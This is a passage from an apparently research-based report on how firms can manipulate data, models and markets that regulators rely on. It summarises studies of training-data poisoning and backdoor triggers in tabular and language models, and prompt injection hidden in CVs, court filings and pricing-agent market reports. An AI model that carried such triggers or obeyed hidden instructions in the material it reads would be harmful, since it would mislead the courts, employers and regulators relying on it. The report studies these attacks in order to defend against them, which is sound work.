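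Alfeld and colleagues also tried the method on US natural-gas prices from 2014, with a model that used the last five prices to forecast the next ten. One attacker wanted the forecast to spike on the fifth and tenth days, to 0.15 above the average price in the units of the series. Another wanted dips of the same size. Both could only raise the past prices, by no more than 0.1 in total. The first attacker came close to the best path the model allowed. The second nearly got the later dip but largely missed the earlier one, because it couldn't lower any price. In further tests, the best attack's advantage over simpler ones shrank as the researchers tightened a limit on each change. They suggest that closer inspection or harsher penalties could tighten this limit in practice.

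In recent studies of electricity forecasting, the attacker tampers with the training data. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) considers a regression fitted to past electricity demand after an attacker has raised or lowered some of the figures. If the attacker raises a random 30 percent of the figures by 20 percent, a least-squares forecast will be about 6 percent too high on average. Unlike most poisoning of regressions, this attack pushes predictions in a chosen direction, as a seller's would. *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality* (2025) makes small, bounded changes to the demand data used to train models that recommend how much power to generate, so that they recommend more than the grid needs.

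*Mind the Intention* (2026) traces how an attack on a solar forecast affects a local grid. The attacker poisons the forecasting model's training data and later uses a trigger to inflate the forecast. In a case study on a standard test network, the inflated forecast led the operator's software to store too little energy in batteries. The network then had to interrupt electric-car charging in the evening and buy power at peak prices. Two voltage controls that also depended on the forecast were unaffected, despite the large error.

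A generator with power to sell at the peak would profit from such an error. But the next day the operator can compare the solar forecast with the metered output, and repeated errors in one direction would look suspicious. A regulator that benchmarks network costs has no such check, because nobody measures what an efficient company would have spent.

### Triggers in tables and language models

A tabular foundation model learns in advance from a large collection of data. It then predicts each new case from a table of labelled examples, without being refitted. An attacker who can alter the table can influence every prediction made with it, much as if the table were training data.

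In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) gave two such models 2,000 labelled examples of network traffic and asked them to tell malicious traffic from harmless traffic. They planted a trigger in ten of the examples. One model then classified 96 percent of the malicious traffic with that trigger as harmless, and the other model did so for 99.7 percent. Accuracy on traffic without the trigger hardly changed. The trigger used values far outside the normal range, so a simple check of the examples might have caught it.

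Making the models less accurate overall took far more poisoned data. When the researchers relabelled malicious examples as harmless, both models were still more than 99 percent accurate at 10 percent corruption. At 20 percent, their accuracy fell to 98.9 percent and 88.2 percent.

Nassiri and colleagues also tested a form of selective reporting, in which the attacker filled part of the table with genuine, correctly labelled examples that most resembled the opposite class. This did no systematic harm, even when the attacker chose 20 percent of the table. The result is reassuring only about this method of selection. It doesn't apply to a gas trader who reports only expensive deals to a price index, since each of those deals raises the average directly.

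*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared the tabular foundation model TabPFN with XGBoost, a widely used conventional method, on 49 other classification datasets. TabPFN had a higher average score under all eight kinds of corruption, though in one case the gap was within the margin of error. It had also scored higher on clean data. Neither study covered models that output numbers, so it is still an open question how far a few bad rows could shift a predicted price.

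A trigger probably needs few examples because honest data rarely contains it, so training on that data does little to remove the model's response to it. Every honest return, by contrast, moves an average back towards the truth.

The most striking evidence that a few poisoned examples can be enough to compromise a model comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models normally train on more text, so in the main comparison the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each contained ordinary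 text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed share of the data, which earlier studies had assumed was necessary, and a larger training set gives less protection than its size suggests.

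The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in a second experiment, where the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. The same was true in fine-tuning, the later stage of training on selected examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. It is a very simple behaviour and of little use to someone who wants a particular price. They don't know whether more complex behaviour would take more documents. They did not test whether the gibberish trigger would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger. They state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a realistic system.

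Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent respond to a trigger by issuing a command of the attacker's choice, and whether this backdoor would survive later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with poison making up 0.1 percent of the text, and then used clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer. In the largest model, an ordinary-looking trigger produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of test requests, compared with 10.5 percent for a rare trigger that the attacker had to insert. The backdoor survived the clean training and worked better in larger models.

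At 0.1 percent of the training data, the false text came to about 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the amount in the 250 documents. The attack still worked sometimes at 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the earlier study. Because Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, we can't tell from their results whether the absolute amount of poison or its share of the training data matters for this kind of behaviour.

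The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so an authority that checked only a model's general accuracy would not notice the trigger. But a company that wants a higher tariff would have to plant its text before the developer trained the model, then hope the authority chose that model. Altering the documents given to the finished model would usually be easier.

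## Tests of language models that read manipulated text

A pricing formula uses only the numbers in fixed fields. A network company could write "these costs are unavoidable" beside every figure in its annual return, and the weighted average would not change. If the authority instead gives the return to a language model and asks how well the company has justified its costs, that sentence becomes part of the input, and nobody can calculate in advance how much it will affect the answer.

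### Orders and evidence in the same text

A language model receives the operator's instructions and the material it has to judge as a single text. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an outsider who supplies the material can insert extra instructions or data into it, an attack known as prompt injection. The model has only learned from examples which words to treat as instructions and which as evidence, and it can confuse the two.

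A company that wanted a higher tariff could hide a command in white type, telling the model to rate its costs as fully justified. It could also hide a false claim that only the model would read, such as that it holds an engineering certificate. Or it could write openly that analysts expect cable prices to soar. A filter for commands would not catch that sentence, which might even be true. A careful human reader would also give it some weight, so the authority can't simply instruct the model to ignore persuasion.

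All of this is decision-time manipulation, unlike the poisoned training documents in the laboratory attacks.

### Commentary in a simulated market

Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested how market commentary affects language models that set prices. In their simulation, two or three firms sold similar products that cost a dollar to make, and each firm used a model to set its price. Each model received recent prices, its own firm's profits and the formula that determined demand. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and most conditions had five runs.

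The attacker could edit only the market report that one firm's model received. The most damaging edit added the line "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand," although demand in the simulation had not changed. Other edits changed the format of a rival's price, for example from 1.47 to "147 cents", or the order of the firms.

Lee and Park measured the results with a profit index. With two firms, an index of 0 means each firm earns 22.3 cents per potential customer, the profit when neither can gain by changing its price alone. An index of 1 means each earns 33.7 cents, the most they could earn by setting prices together. The table converts the index into cents for six of the twelve models, averaged over both firms.

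| Model | Profit without the added line | Profit with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 20.6 | −21.7 |
| Llama-8B | 8.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-70B | 22.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-72B | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 29.3 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.5 | 17.6 |

A firm that sells at cost earns nothing, so Llama-70B, Qwen-72B and GPT-4o probably ended up pricing close to cost. The two small models priced far below cost. If both firms charged the same price, a loss of 21.7 cents implies a price of about 57 cents for a product that costs them a dollar.

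Lee and Park conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust. The two largest Qwen models showed the smallest changes in that family, but they were earning only 4 to 6 cents before the attack, so their earnings had little room to fall.

The other firm's model received an unaltered report, but it also lowered its price in response to its rival's cut. With two firms, its price moved by 83 to 99 percent as much as the target's. An attacker would share the losses if it let its own model respond, and would lose most of its customers if it kept its price up. The buyer clearly benefits, and has the same interest as the buyers who understated their prices in the theory of misreporting.

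A seller would want the opposite effect, and some format changes produced it. Llama-8B's average profit rose from 8.7 to about 23 cents across the seven formats tested. This result is uncertain because the same model earned 31.3 cents with no attack in a separate set of runs for the control experiments. The two unattacked baselines therefore differ by more than the average effect of formatting. The line about weakening demand led to heavy losses in both sets of runs.

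### Controls and defences

To check whether any added text would disturb the models, Lee and Park also inserted neutral sentences, such as one saying that firms set prices over a series of rounds. They tested three such sentences on three models and found no statistically significant effect in any of the nine comparisons. When they pooled the sentences, they found a drop for Llama-8B, but the line about weakening demand had more than five times the effect. A simple program that computed prices from the demand formula was unaffected because it never read the commentary.

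These controls show that the content of the sentence mattered, but not that the models were irrational. The sentence makes a false factual claim, and a human manager who read it might also have cut prices. The models erred by giving an unsupported remark more weight than the demand formula they already had.

One defence deleted every line labelled "Market signal:" from the market report and standardised some of the price formats before the model read it. Under attack, this turned Gemma-9B's loss of 21.7 cents into a profit of 26.4 cents. The test was easy because every injected sentence carried the label that the defence looked for. The defence worked less reliably against format changes, and it did not change the order of the firms.

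The other defence told the model to keep its price between $1.00 and $2.50, never to price below cost, and not to change the price by more than 15 percent a round. The software then adjusted any price that broke these limits. This stopped the target from selling at a loss, but the attack could still push its price down towards cost while staying within the limits. In the four small models tested, average profits under attack were between about 1 and 3 cents. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with the limits than without them, earning about 10 cents instead of 17.6.

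Lee and Park also trained classifiers on the models' internal activations, and these could reliably tell attacked inputs from normal ones. However, the classifiers were trained on the same kinds of attack they were tested on, and were never given honest commentary. Demand in a real market does sometimes weaken, and a system that deletes every remark saying so loses useful information. Lee and Park want the next tests to check whether a model can use informative commentary and still resist unsupported claims. They also say that their simulations don't establish that any competitor is manipulating text this way in a real market.

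### A model that nobody uses

A firm may be able to change the rules of a market without altering any text that a model reads. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, call one such case the Poisoned Apple effect. Two parties, Alice and Bob, each choose a language model to bargain for them. A regulator wants the fairest result and chooses the rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages and how many rounds they have.

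In the worked example, four models are available. Under the fairest rules, Alice earns 0.49, Bob earns 0.50 and fairness is 1.00. Alice then releases a fifth model, which both of them may use. If the regulator kept the same rules, Alice would use the new model and fairness would fall to 0.976. Another set of rules gives a fairness of 0.990, so the regulator switches. Nobody uses the new model under those rules, but the threat that Alice would use it has raised her earnings to 0.52 and reduced Bob's to 0.46.

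Shapira and colleagues estimated how often this could happen using an existing set of 80,100 games among 13 language models, covering bargaining, trade and persuasion. They computed what the two parties and the regulator would choose for every combination of available models, then added one more model at a time. Many additions helped one party and hurt the other. In up to about 30% of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and neither party used the new model.

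Letting the regulator ban a model made the effect more common. In bargaining with a regulator that wanted fairness, the effect's share of the cases in which one party gained and the other lost rose from 25.0 to 40.6 percent when the regulator could ban one model. The regulator can ban a model before or after the new one is released, and its best combination of rules and ban may change after the release in a way that leaves the new model available. The effect became less common once the regulator could ban many models, though in some settings it never disappeared.

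Models actually played the games, but the choices of Alice, Bob and the regulator were calculated. In those calculations, the regulator knows every payoff in advance and changes the rules immediately. The count includes every possible release, even those no one had a reason to make, so it does not measure how often a firm could profit from the trick, which resembles lobbying over a model's variables. Shapira and colleagues describe their results as controlled evidence, "not as a field measurement".

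### Hidden text in court filings

In August 2026, a Connecticut court punished a plaintiff for hiding instructions in his filings. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, used tiny white text to instruct any AI system that read the document to agree with him and to treat a clerk's earlier ruling as an error. He claimed he was auditing the court's AI systems. The judge didn't believe him, partly because he had hidden more text after a warning and again on the morning of the hearing.

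The court did not use AI to review filings, so the instructions had no effect on any ruling. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that a person working in the court found them. The judge withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically and required him to file on paper. The judge also pointed out a gap in the court's AI rules, which require people to check a system's output but do not cover tampering with its input.

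Brazilian courts use AI to process cases. In spring 2026, the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, one of the country's highest courts, announced that it had found attempted injections in several filings and had begun a systematic investigation, according to *Skrytý text v životopisu či u soudu*, an article in the Czech business newspaper e15.

Marques reports in *Prompt injection* that a labour court in the northern state of Pará fined two lawyers after Galileu, an AI tool that helps labour courts draft rulings, led to the discovery of a hidden command. OAB-MT, the bar association of the state of Mato Grosso, published an analysis that calls the court's ruling of 12 May 2026 the first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection. The court upheld part of the claim because the defendant had failed to respond, so the result is not evidence that the command worked.

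In a technical note, CNJ (2026), the council that oversees Brazil's courts, has since welcomed a proposed security programme because it treats prompt injection as a risk to manage rather than a series of isolated incidents. According to e15, rules adopted in June require courts' software to preserve a document's visual formatting when extracting its text. The software can then detect white text on a white background, which a human reader was not supposed to see.

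### CVs and research papers

Court cases show that people try this, but not how many. The best count comes from the CV study by Zhang and colleagues, who searched 196,682 CVs held by the recruitment company hireEZ. They used a detector to find text that software could extract but a person couldn't see, and a language model to classify whether the hiding appeared deliberate. This flagged 2,030 CVs, about 1 percent.

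The true share could be lower or higher. In a sample checked by hand, about 86 percent of the detector's hits were real. If that rate held for all the hits, roughly 1,750 would be real. Zhang and colleagues still treat 1 percent as a lower bound, because the detector may have missed some CVs. They found no hidden text in 100 CVs that had passed both this detector and a second one, but that result is compatible with hidden text in up to about 3 percent of such CVs, three times the share they flagged.

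Instructions made up 9.5 percent of the flagged cases in the study's more recent data set and 4.3 percent in the longer one. The other flagged CVs contained hidden lists of skills, invented experience or phrases copied from the job advertisement. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, when the usual target was a keyword search, so much of the prompt injection counted in the study is an older technique that also works on simpler software. In the longer data set, the share of CVs flagged rose from 0.6–0.8 percent in 2019–2023 to about 1.2 percent in 2024, then fell to 0.67 percent by late 2025.

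In a test on these CVs, two general-purpose detectors that look mainly for commands caught only 5 and 7 percent of the manipulated files, and a third flagged almost everything. Comparing the visible page with the extracted text worked much better, but that would not expose a lie written in visible text. Filters can also fail once attackers adapt. According to e15, researchers from several AI companies and universities tested 12 recent defences, many of which had stopped nearly all attacks in standard tests. Attackers who could adapt to each defence beat most of the 12 more than 90 percent of the time.

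Zhang and colleagues had no data on who got an interview, so their 1 percent figure measures attempts, not successes. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them did it, but the advantage collapsed when many did. This is somewhat reassuring for an employer with one job to fill, because rankings depend only on differences between candidates. It would not protect a public payer that pays each hospital according to the severity that hospital reports, since widespread exaggeration would raise the total bill.

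Some academics have tried the same thing on reviewers. An analysis cited by e15 found 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Some authors said they meant to catch reviewers who secretly delegated their work to AI. But the instructions often asked for a favourable review, which makes that defence less convincing.

These cases come from courts and recruitment, so they can't show whether anyone bidding for a public contract has manipulated text in this way. The incentive could be much larger in public procurement, where an entire contract is at stake. Albania's government announced in 2025 that an AI system called Diella would take over decisions on public tenders. If such a system reads the bids themselves, a bidder has the same opportunity to manipulate the text as a litigant or a job applicant.

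### When some manipulation might help

*Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (Gans, 2025) presents an economic model of peer review in which eliminating manipulation is not always the best policy. Authors can hide instructions in their papers, and referees can either read a paper themselves or leave it to an AI system. If AI reviews are cheap, referees may delegate every paper. If the reviews are also poor, they provide too little information about which papers are good, and the market for papers collapses.

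A moderate chance of detection can prevent this collapse, because only researchers with weak papers then risk manipulating. A hidden instruction therefore becomes a sign of a weak paper, and referees have a reason to read some papers themselves. If detection were certain, nobody would manipulate, and referees would lose that signal.

The benefit disappears when AI reviews are of medium or high quality. Strong detection is then the best policy, because referees can safely leave the reviewing to AI. Even when AI reviews are poor, the argument holds only if weak applicants are the ones who cheat and human readers can step in.

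A tariff regulator could not count on the first of these conditions, because efficient electricity companies also gained from padding in the simulated cost comparison. If efficient companies also gained from hiding text in their business plans, catching a company doing so would show that it had cheated, but not whether its costs were too high.

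## Experiments with people on disclosed rules, market prices and paid auditors

The insurer in the hospital example could choose a better slope only because it knew what it cost each hospital to pad its severity scores. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured such costs in a field experiment in Kenya by paying people to change how they used their phones. They then built the estimated costs into a linear model and tested it on people who could earn money by fooling it.

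### Measuring what manipulation costs

Digital lenders in Kenya use data from applicants' phones to decide whom to lend to, and some borrowers try to exploit this. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a scam artist who used 30 SIM cards to work out one lender's model, then took $30,000 from the firm in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid rewards instead. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones in Nairobi.

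In some weeks, participants earned the same whatever they did, which showed how they normally used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered each person a randomly chosen payment for a randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Because the offers were random, the researchers could attribute changes in behaviour to the payments. Their model is the linear-quadratic one from the hospital example, in which

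change in behaviour = payment per action / c

and a larger c means that the behaviour is harder to change. The table shows some of their estimates for a typical participant.

| Behaviour | Estimated c | Extra actions a week if each earns one cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

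The ranking is plausible, since people can send texts themselves but need someone else to call them. The individual figures are less certain. A simpler comparison of paid and unpaid weeks gave 24.5 extra texts for each cent, with a standard error of 16.1.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour, with those at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy as those at the 10th. Participants who rated their own technical skills as advanced found it only 9 percent easier on average, so a designer who knew about those skills would still be unable to explain most of the variation. As with the hospitals, no single correction to everyone's payment could remove this variation.

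All of this was real-action manipulation, which an input audit would not have caught.

### The cost of disclosing a rule

Björkegren and colleagues then trained rules to predict eight characteristics, including income, marital status and performance on a reasoning test. For each, they compared a standard rule with a manipulation-robust rule. They fitted the standard rule with LASSO, a regression method that drops weak predictors, and assumed that people would keep behaving as they had in the unpaid weeks. For the robust rule, they used the estimated costs to predict how people would behave once the rule was in force.

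For income, the standard rule added 0.63 cents to a person's payment for each call made and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule added 0.54 cents for each call but deducted only 0.11 cents for each text, because people can easily change how much they text.

In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, if it classified them as, for example, high earners. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw how much each behaviour would add or deduct and had a calculator for trying out different choices. The table gives the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received, averaged over all the targets, with standard errors in brackets.

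| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Rule kept secret | $3.78 (0.08) | $3.71 (0.07) |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 (0.17) | $4.13 (0.13) |

Disclosure made the standard rule 23 percent less accurate, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly 11 to 35 percent. For the disclosed robust rule, the loss was 9.3 percent, with a standard error of 4.2 points and a 95 percent range of roughly 1 to 18 percent. The difference in accuracy between the two disclosed rules was statistically significant across all targets together, but not for income alone.

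Both losses are measured against the error of the secret standard rule, because the researchers wanted to know what an organisation would lose by switching from that rule to an open robust one. The robust rule lost about 11 percent when open, compared with its own error when secret.

Secrecy worked well here, partly because people guessed badly. When they did not know the rule, only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when they did. But participants had little time to work out a secret rule, while a regulated company has years. The experiment was also designed so that nobody who had seen the rule for a target later faced a secret version for the same target.

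### How far the Kenyan figures travel

The 23 percent figure depends heavily on this experiment's design. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favoured targets for which the standard and robust rules differed, and that such targets tend to be more sensitive to manipulation than randomly selected ones.

The rules were also poor predictors to begin with, since phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income. If errors from manipulation are unrelated to a model's other errors, their squares add, and disclosure added the equivalent of a separate error of about 2.70 dollars to the standard rule. An added error of that size would nearly triple the total error of a model that was typically wrong by one dollar. A percentage loss measured on a weak model could therefore greatly understate the loss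 for a good one.

A further doubt comes from a check in the appendix that leaves out people whom the app had previously paid for any of the behaviours in the rule they faced. Among the rest, the standard rule's error was 5.12 dollars when secret and 4.68 dollars when disclosed, so disclosure did not appear to do harm. The comparison is weak, because the figure for the secret rule has a standard error of 45 cents, but it does not support a 23 percent loss from disclosure. The robust rule still did better than the standard one when both were disclosed, with an error of 4.11 dollars. The evidence that robust training helps is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much harm disclosure does.

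The method helped even though its model of behaviour was not always accurate. The model predicted an error of 7.78 dollars for the disclosed standard rule, far above the actual 4.64, but came close for the robust rule. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that steering the rule away from behaviours that are very easy to manipulate may be enough.

An authority that cannot run such an experiment could ask people for estimates instead. The researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in a simulation for income, using these answers reduced the disclosed rule's error from 3.88 to 3.64 dollars, compared with 3.59 using the measured costs. They made almost no difference for the reasoning test. In another simulation, repeated refitting, which needs no cost estimates,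 came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, then became less accurate again.

A regulator would struggle to repeat the experiment on the companies it supervises. Ofgem's 14 electricity distributors would be too few to estimate separately how hard each item in their accounts is to manipulate. Each company would also know that its behaviour in the trial would affect later tariffs, so it could gain by hiding how easily it can manipulate its figures, much as an advertiser may bid low to keep future reserve prices down. The phone users in the experiment had no such motive, because each was one of 1,557 and had almost no influence on the estimates.

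A dominant firm would probably also exploit a published rule more fully than the participants did. They earned about 4 dollars a week under the disclosed rules and planned their response with sliders on a phone. A firm with millions at stake could have analysts search for the cheapest combination of changes, and its lawyers could challenge a robust rule for giving little weight to something that drives costs. The ranking of inputs by how hard they are to change seems more likely to carry over to firms than the size of the response, provided the authority works out the ranking for firms rather than people.

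### Pushing prices in 817 markets

An authority might rely on a market instead of a fitted model to combine what many people know. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents for a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 60 percent. According to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), these prices are the main or only public estimates for some questions, such as how certain conflicts will end. But once officials base a decision on the price, anyone affected by the decision has a reason to trade to move it.

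Many economists have argued that such manipulation would be short-lived, because other traders profit by betting against a wrong price. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on Manifold, a platform where users traded in a currency they could buy with dollars and convert into charitable donations but not back into cash. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly chose whether to raise each market's price by 5 percentage points, lower it by 5 points or leave it alone. The sample contained 817 markets, on subjects from elections and wars to interest rates and the Oscars.

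| Time after the trade | Gap between markets pushed up and down | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | about 10 points | – |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 0.4 |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 0.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 1.4 |

More than half of the original gap remained after 60 days, counting 46 markets that had already settled. Without those markets, the gap was 5.9 points.

The researchers' model suggests why other traders do not fully correct the price. Someone who believes the probability is 50 percent will bet against a price of 55, but only up to the amount they are willing to risk. Others may treat the higher price as information and revise their estimates. In a simulation of 11 traders who had different beliefs and did not learn from the price, the price moved only about 40 percent of the way back before settling. When traders adopted the market price as their own belief, the price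 did not move back at all.

A manipulator can sometimes move a market price at little expense. Manifold's software takes the other side of each trade. It holds a stock of "yes" shares, y, and "no" shares, n, and quotes a price of n/(n + y). In a market that opens at 50 percent, it keeps y × n constant. Suppose it starts with 1,000 of each. A manipulator who spends about 106 units gets 201 "yes" shares and raises the price to 55 percent. If the event really has an even chance of happening, those shares are worth 100.5 units on average, so the manipulator expects to lose only about 5 units. Moving the price by 10 points instead of 5 raises the expected loss to about 21 units, roughly four times as much. The expected loss therefore grows roughly with the square of the price change, much like the squared cost of lying in the theory of misreporting.

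Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. After a week, they had moved 33 percent of the way back in markets with at least the median number of traders, and 17 percent in the others. They had moved 47 percent of the way back where Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, had the same question, compared with 23 percent elsewhere, although that difference was only weakly significant. An outside estimate gives traders a source of information other than the manipulated price. But the researchers did not assign these features at random, so other differences between the markets may explain part of the pattern.

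### Small markets and large traders

Rasooly and Rozzi deliberately chose markets that were cheap to move, leaving out any in which moving the price 5 points would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency, or about 2 dollars. The average market had 27 traders. Their results therefore apply better to thin markets on obscure questions than to a presidential election market in which people bet billions.

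They ran a smaller experiment when Manifold introduced markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They moved prices by 4 points in 110 markets, spending an average of 15.72 dollars. Prices again moved part of the way back, but the average price stayed higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down throughout the observation period. The platform announced the end of these markets in February 2025, so the full sample covers six days of prices.

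An earlier experiment had the opposite result. Rasooly and Rozzi describe a 1998 study in which Colin Camerer placed random bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds seemed to vanish within around 20 minutes. Racetrack odds may be harder to manipulate because races are frequent and bettors probably agree more closely on each horse's chances.

None of these experiments had a manipulator with a large stake. Rasooly and Rozzi traded once in each market, while a dominant firm could buy again whenever the price started to fall back. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rich trader with a biased view of an event. The trader could temporarily move the price in proportion to its share of the market's capital, and the distortion was larger and lasted longer when other traders followed the crowd and learned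 slowly. This fits the earlier theory that a reporter with more weight can do more damage, although the traders were software agents rather than people.

Being well known could also make manipulation harder for a large firm. Rasooly and Rozzi switched from 5 to 4 points in their second experiment because their working paper was already circulating, and a series of identical moves might have made traders suspicious. If traders know that a gas supplier gains from a high price, they may treat its purchases as a reason to sell. The supplier could try to avoid this by trading through other firms, but it would have to make side payments to them.

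### When officials stop trusting the price

Suspicion can protect a price from manipulation but also make it less useful. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment on whether managers would base decisions on market prices that someone might have manipulated. Managers made too little use of the information in prices when there were manipulators in the market. Suspicion of manipulation also reduced their trust and led to worse decisions, even when nobody had manipulated anything.

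Suppose an energy ministry plans to pay for extra gas storage if the chance of a winter shortage is above 60 percent. The market price implies 80 percent, and no one has tampered with it. But if officials wrongly suspect that storage owners have been buying contracts to push up the price, they may ignore the price and leave the country short of gas.

A dominant supplier that profits from shortages may then not need to trade. Its analysts could publish reasons to doubt the price, and its lawyers could threaten to challenge any decision based on it. A ministry has more time than a laboratory participant, and might be able to obtain trading records or compare the price with other forecasts. But it also has to defend its decision in public, which could make it more reluctant to rely on a price that someone has questioned.

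### Auditors whom plants could not choose

Audits restore trust in reported data only if the auditors are free to report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, some industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. Their trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. For about half of the plants, selected at random, it made four changes:

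- The trial assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

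The fall in emissions matters because more honest reports could have changed the regulator's records without reducing pollution. Plants presumably cut their emissions because a false certificate no longer protected them from penalties. The trial tested the changes largely as a package, so a regulator that adopted only one of them, such as random assignment, could not count on the full effect.

A dominant firm could put more pressure on its auditors than one of these plants could. Only a few accounting firms may be large enough to audit a national drug maker or power company, and each of them may hope to sell it tax or consulting services later. Even an auditor whom the regulator assigns and pays would then have a reason to please the company. The company could also have its experts dispute an unfavourable finding and its lawyers appeal against it. But a regulator that oversees one large firm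 instead of hundreds of plants can check that firm's data much more thoroughly.

The trial's results apply most directly to data that a second person can re-measure. A technician can return to a chimney and take another reading, and an auditor can compare a drug maker's reported discounts with its customers' invoices. It is much harder to re-check how a company has divided its head-office rent between its gas and electricity businesses.

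## Statistical studies of payment and price systems in use

Researchers who study a payment system from outside can rarely re-measure what firms report, and firms do not tell them when they have distorted the data, so researchers look for patterns that honest data would be unlikely to produce. For example, patients may look sicker when each diagnosis brings in money, trading may surge at the moment when a price is set, or pollution readings may jump on the day a machine replaces a person in recording them. These patterns can also have innocent explanations, and how convincing a study is depends on how well it rules them out.

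### From a diagnosis to a payment

In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Under Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, set higher for members it expects to be costly. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) reports that 55 percent of eligible people were in these private plans in 2025, and projects payments of $615 billion for 2026.

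The governance model here is a linear regression that CMS fits to data from traditional Medicare. It assigns a dollar amount to a member's age, sex and a few other circumstances, then adds an amount for each group of diagnoses the insurer reports from the previous year. The member's risk score is this total divided by the average cost of a person in traditional Medicare.

MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. The payment model assigned $6,726 a year for his age and sex and $1,284 for diabetes without complications, for a total of $8,010. If the insurer also reported vascular disease, the model added $3,620, raising the payment to $11,630. If the average person cost $10,000, the added diagnosis would have raised his risk score from 0.80 to 1.16.

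The risk score also affects how attractive a plan can be. Each insurer bids the amount it needs to cover its members, and CMS multiplies a local benchmark by the plan's average risk score. An insurer that bids below the result receives part of the difference as a rebate, which it must use mainly for extra benefits or lower premiums. The table follows MedPAC's example of two plans with identical members and a monthly benchmark of $952.

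| Per member per month | Plan A | Plan B, which records more diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | $900 | $900 |
| Risk score | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Benchmark × risk score | $923 | $981 |
| Rebate (65% of the difference) | $15 | $52 |
| Total payment | $915 | $952 |

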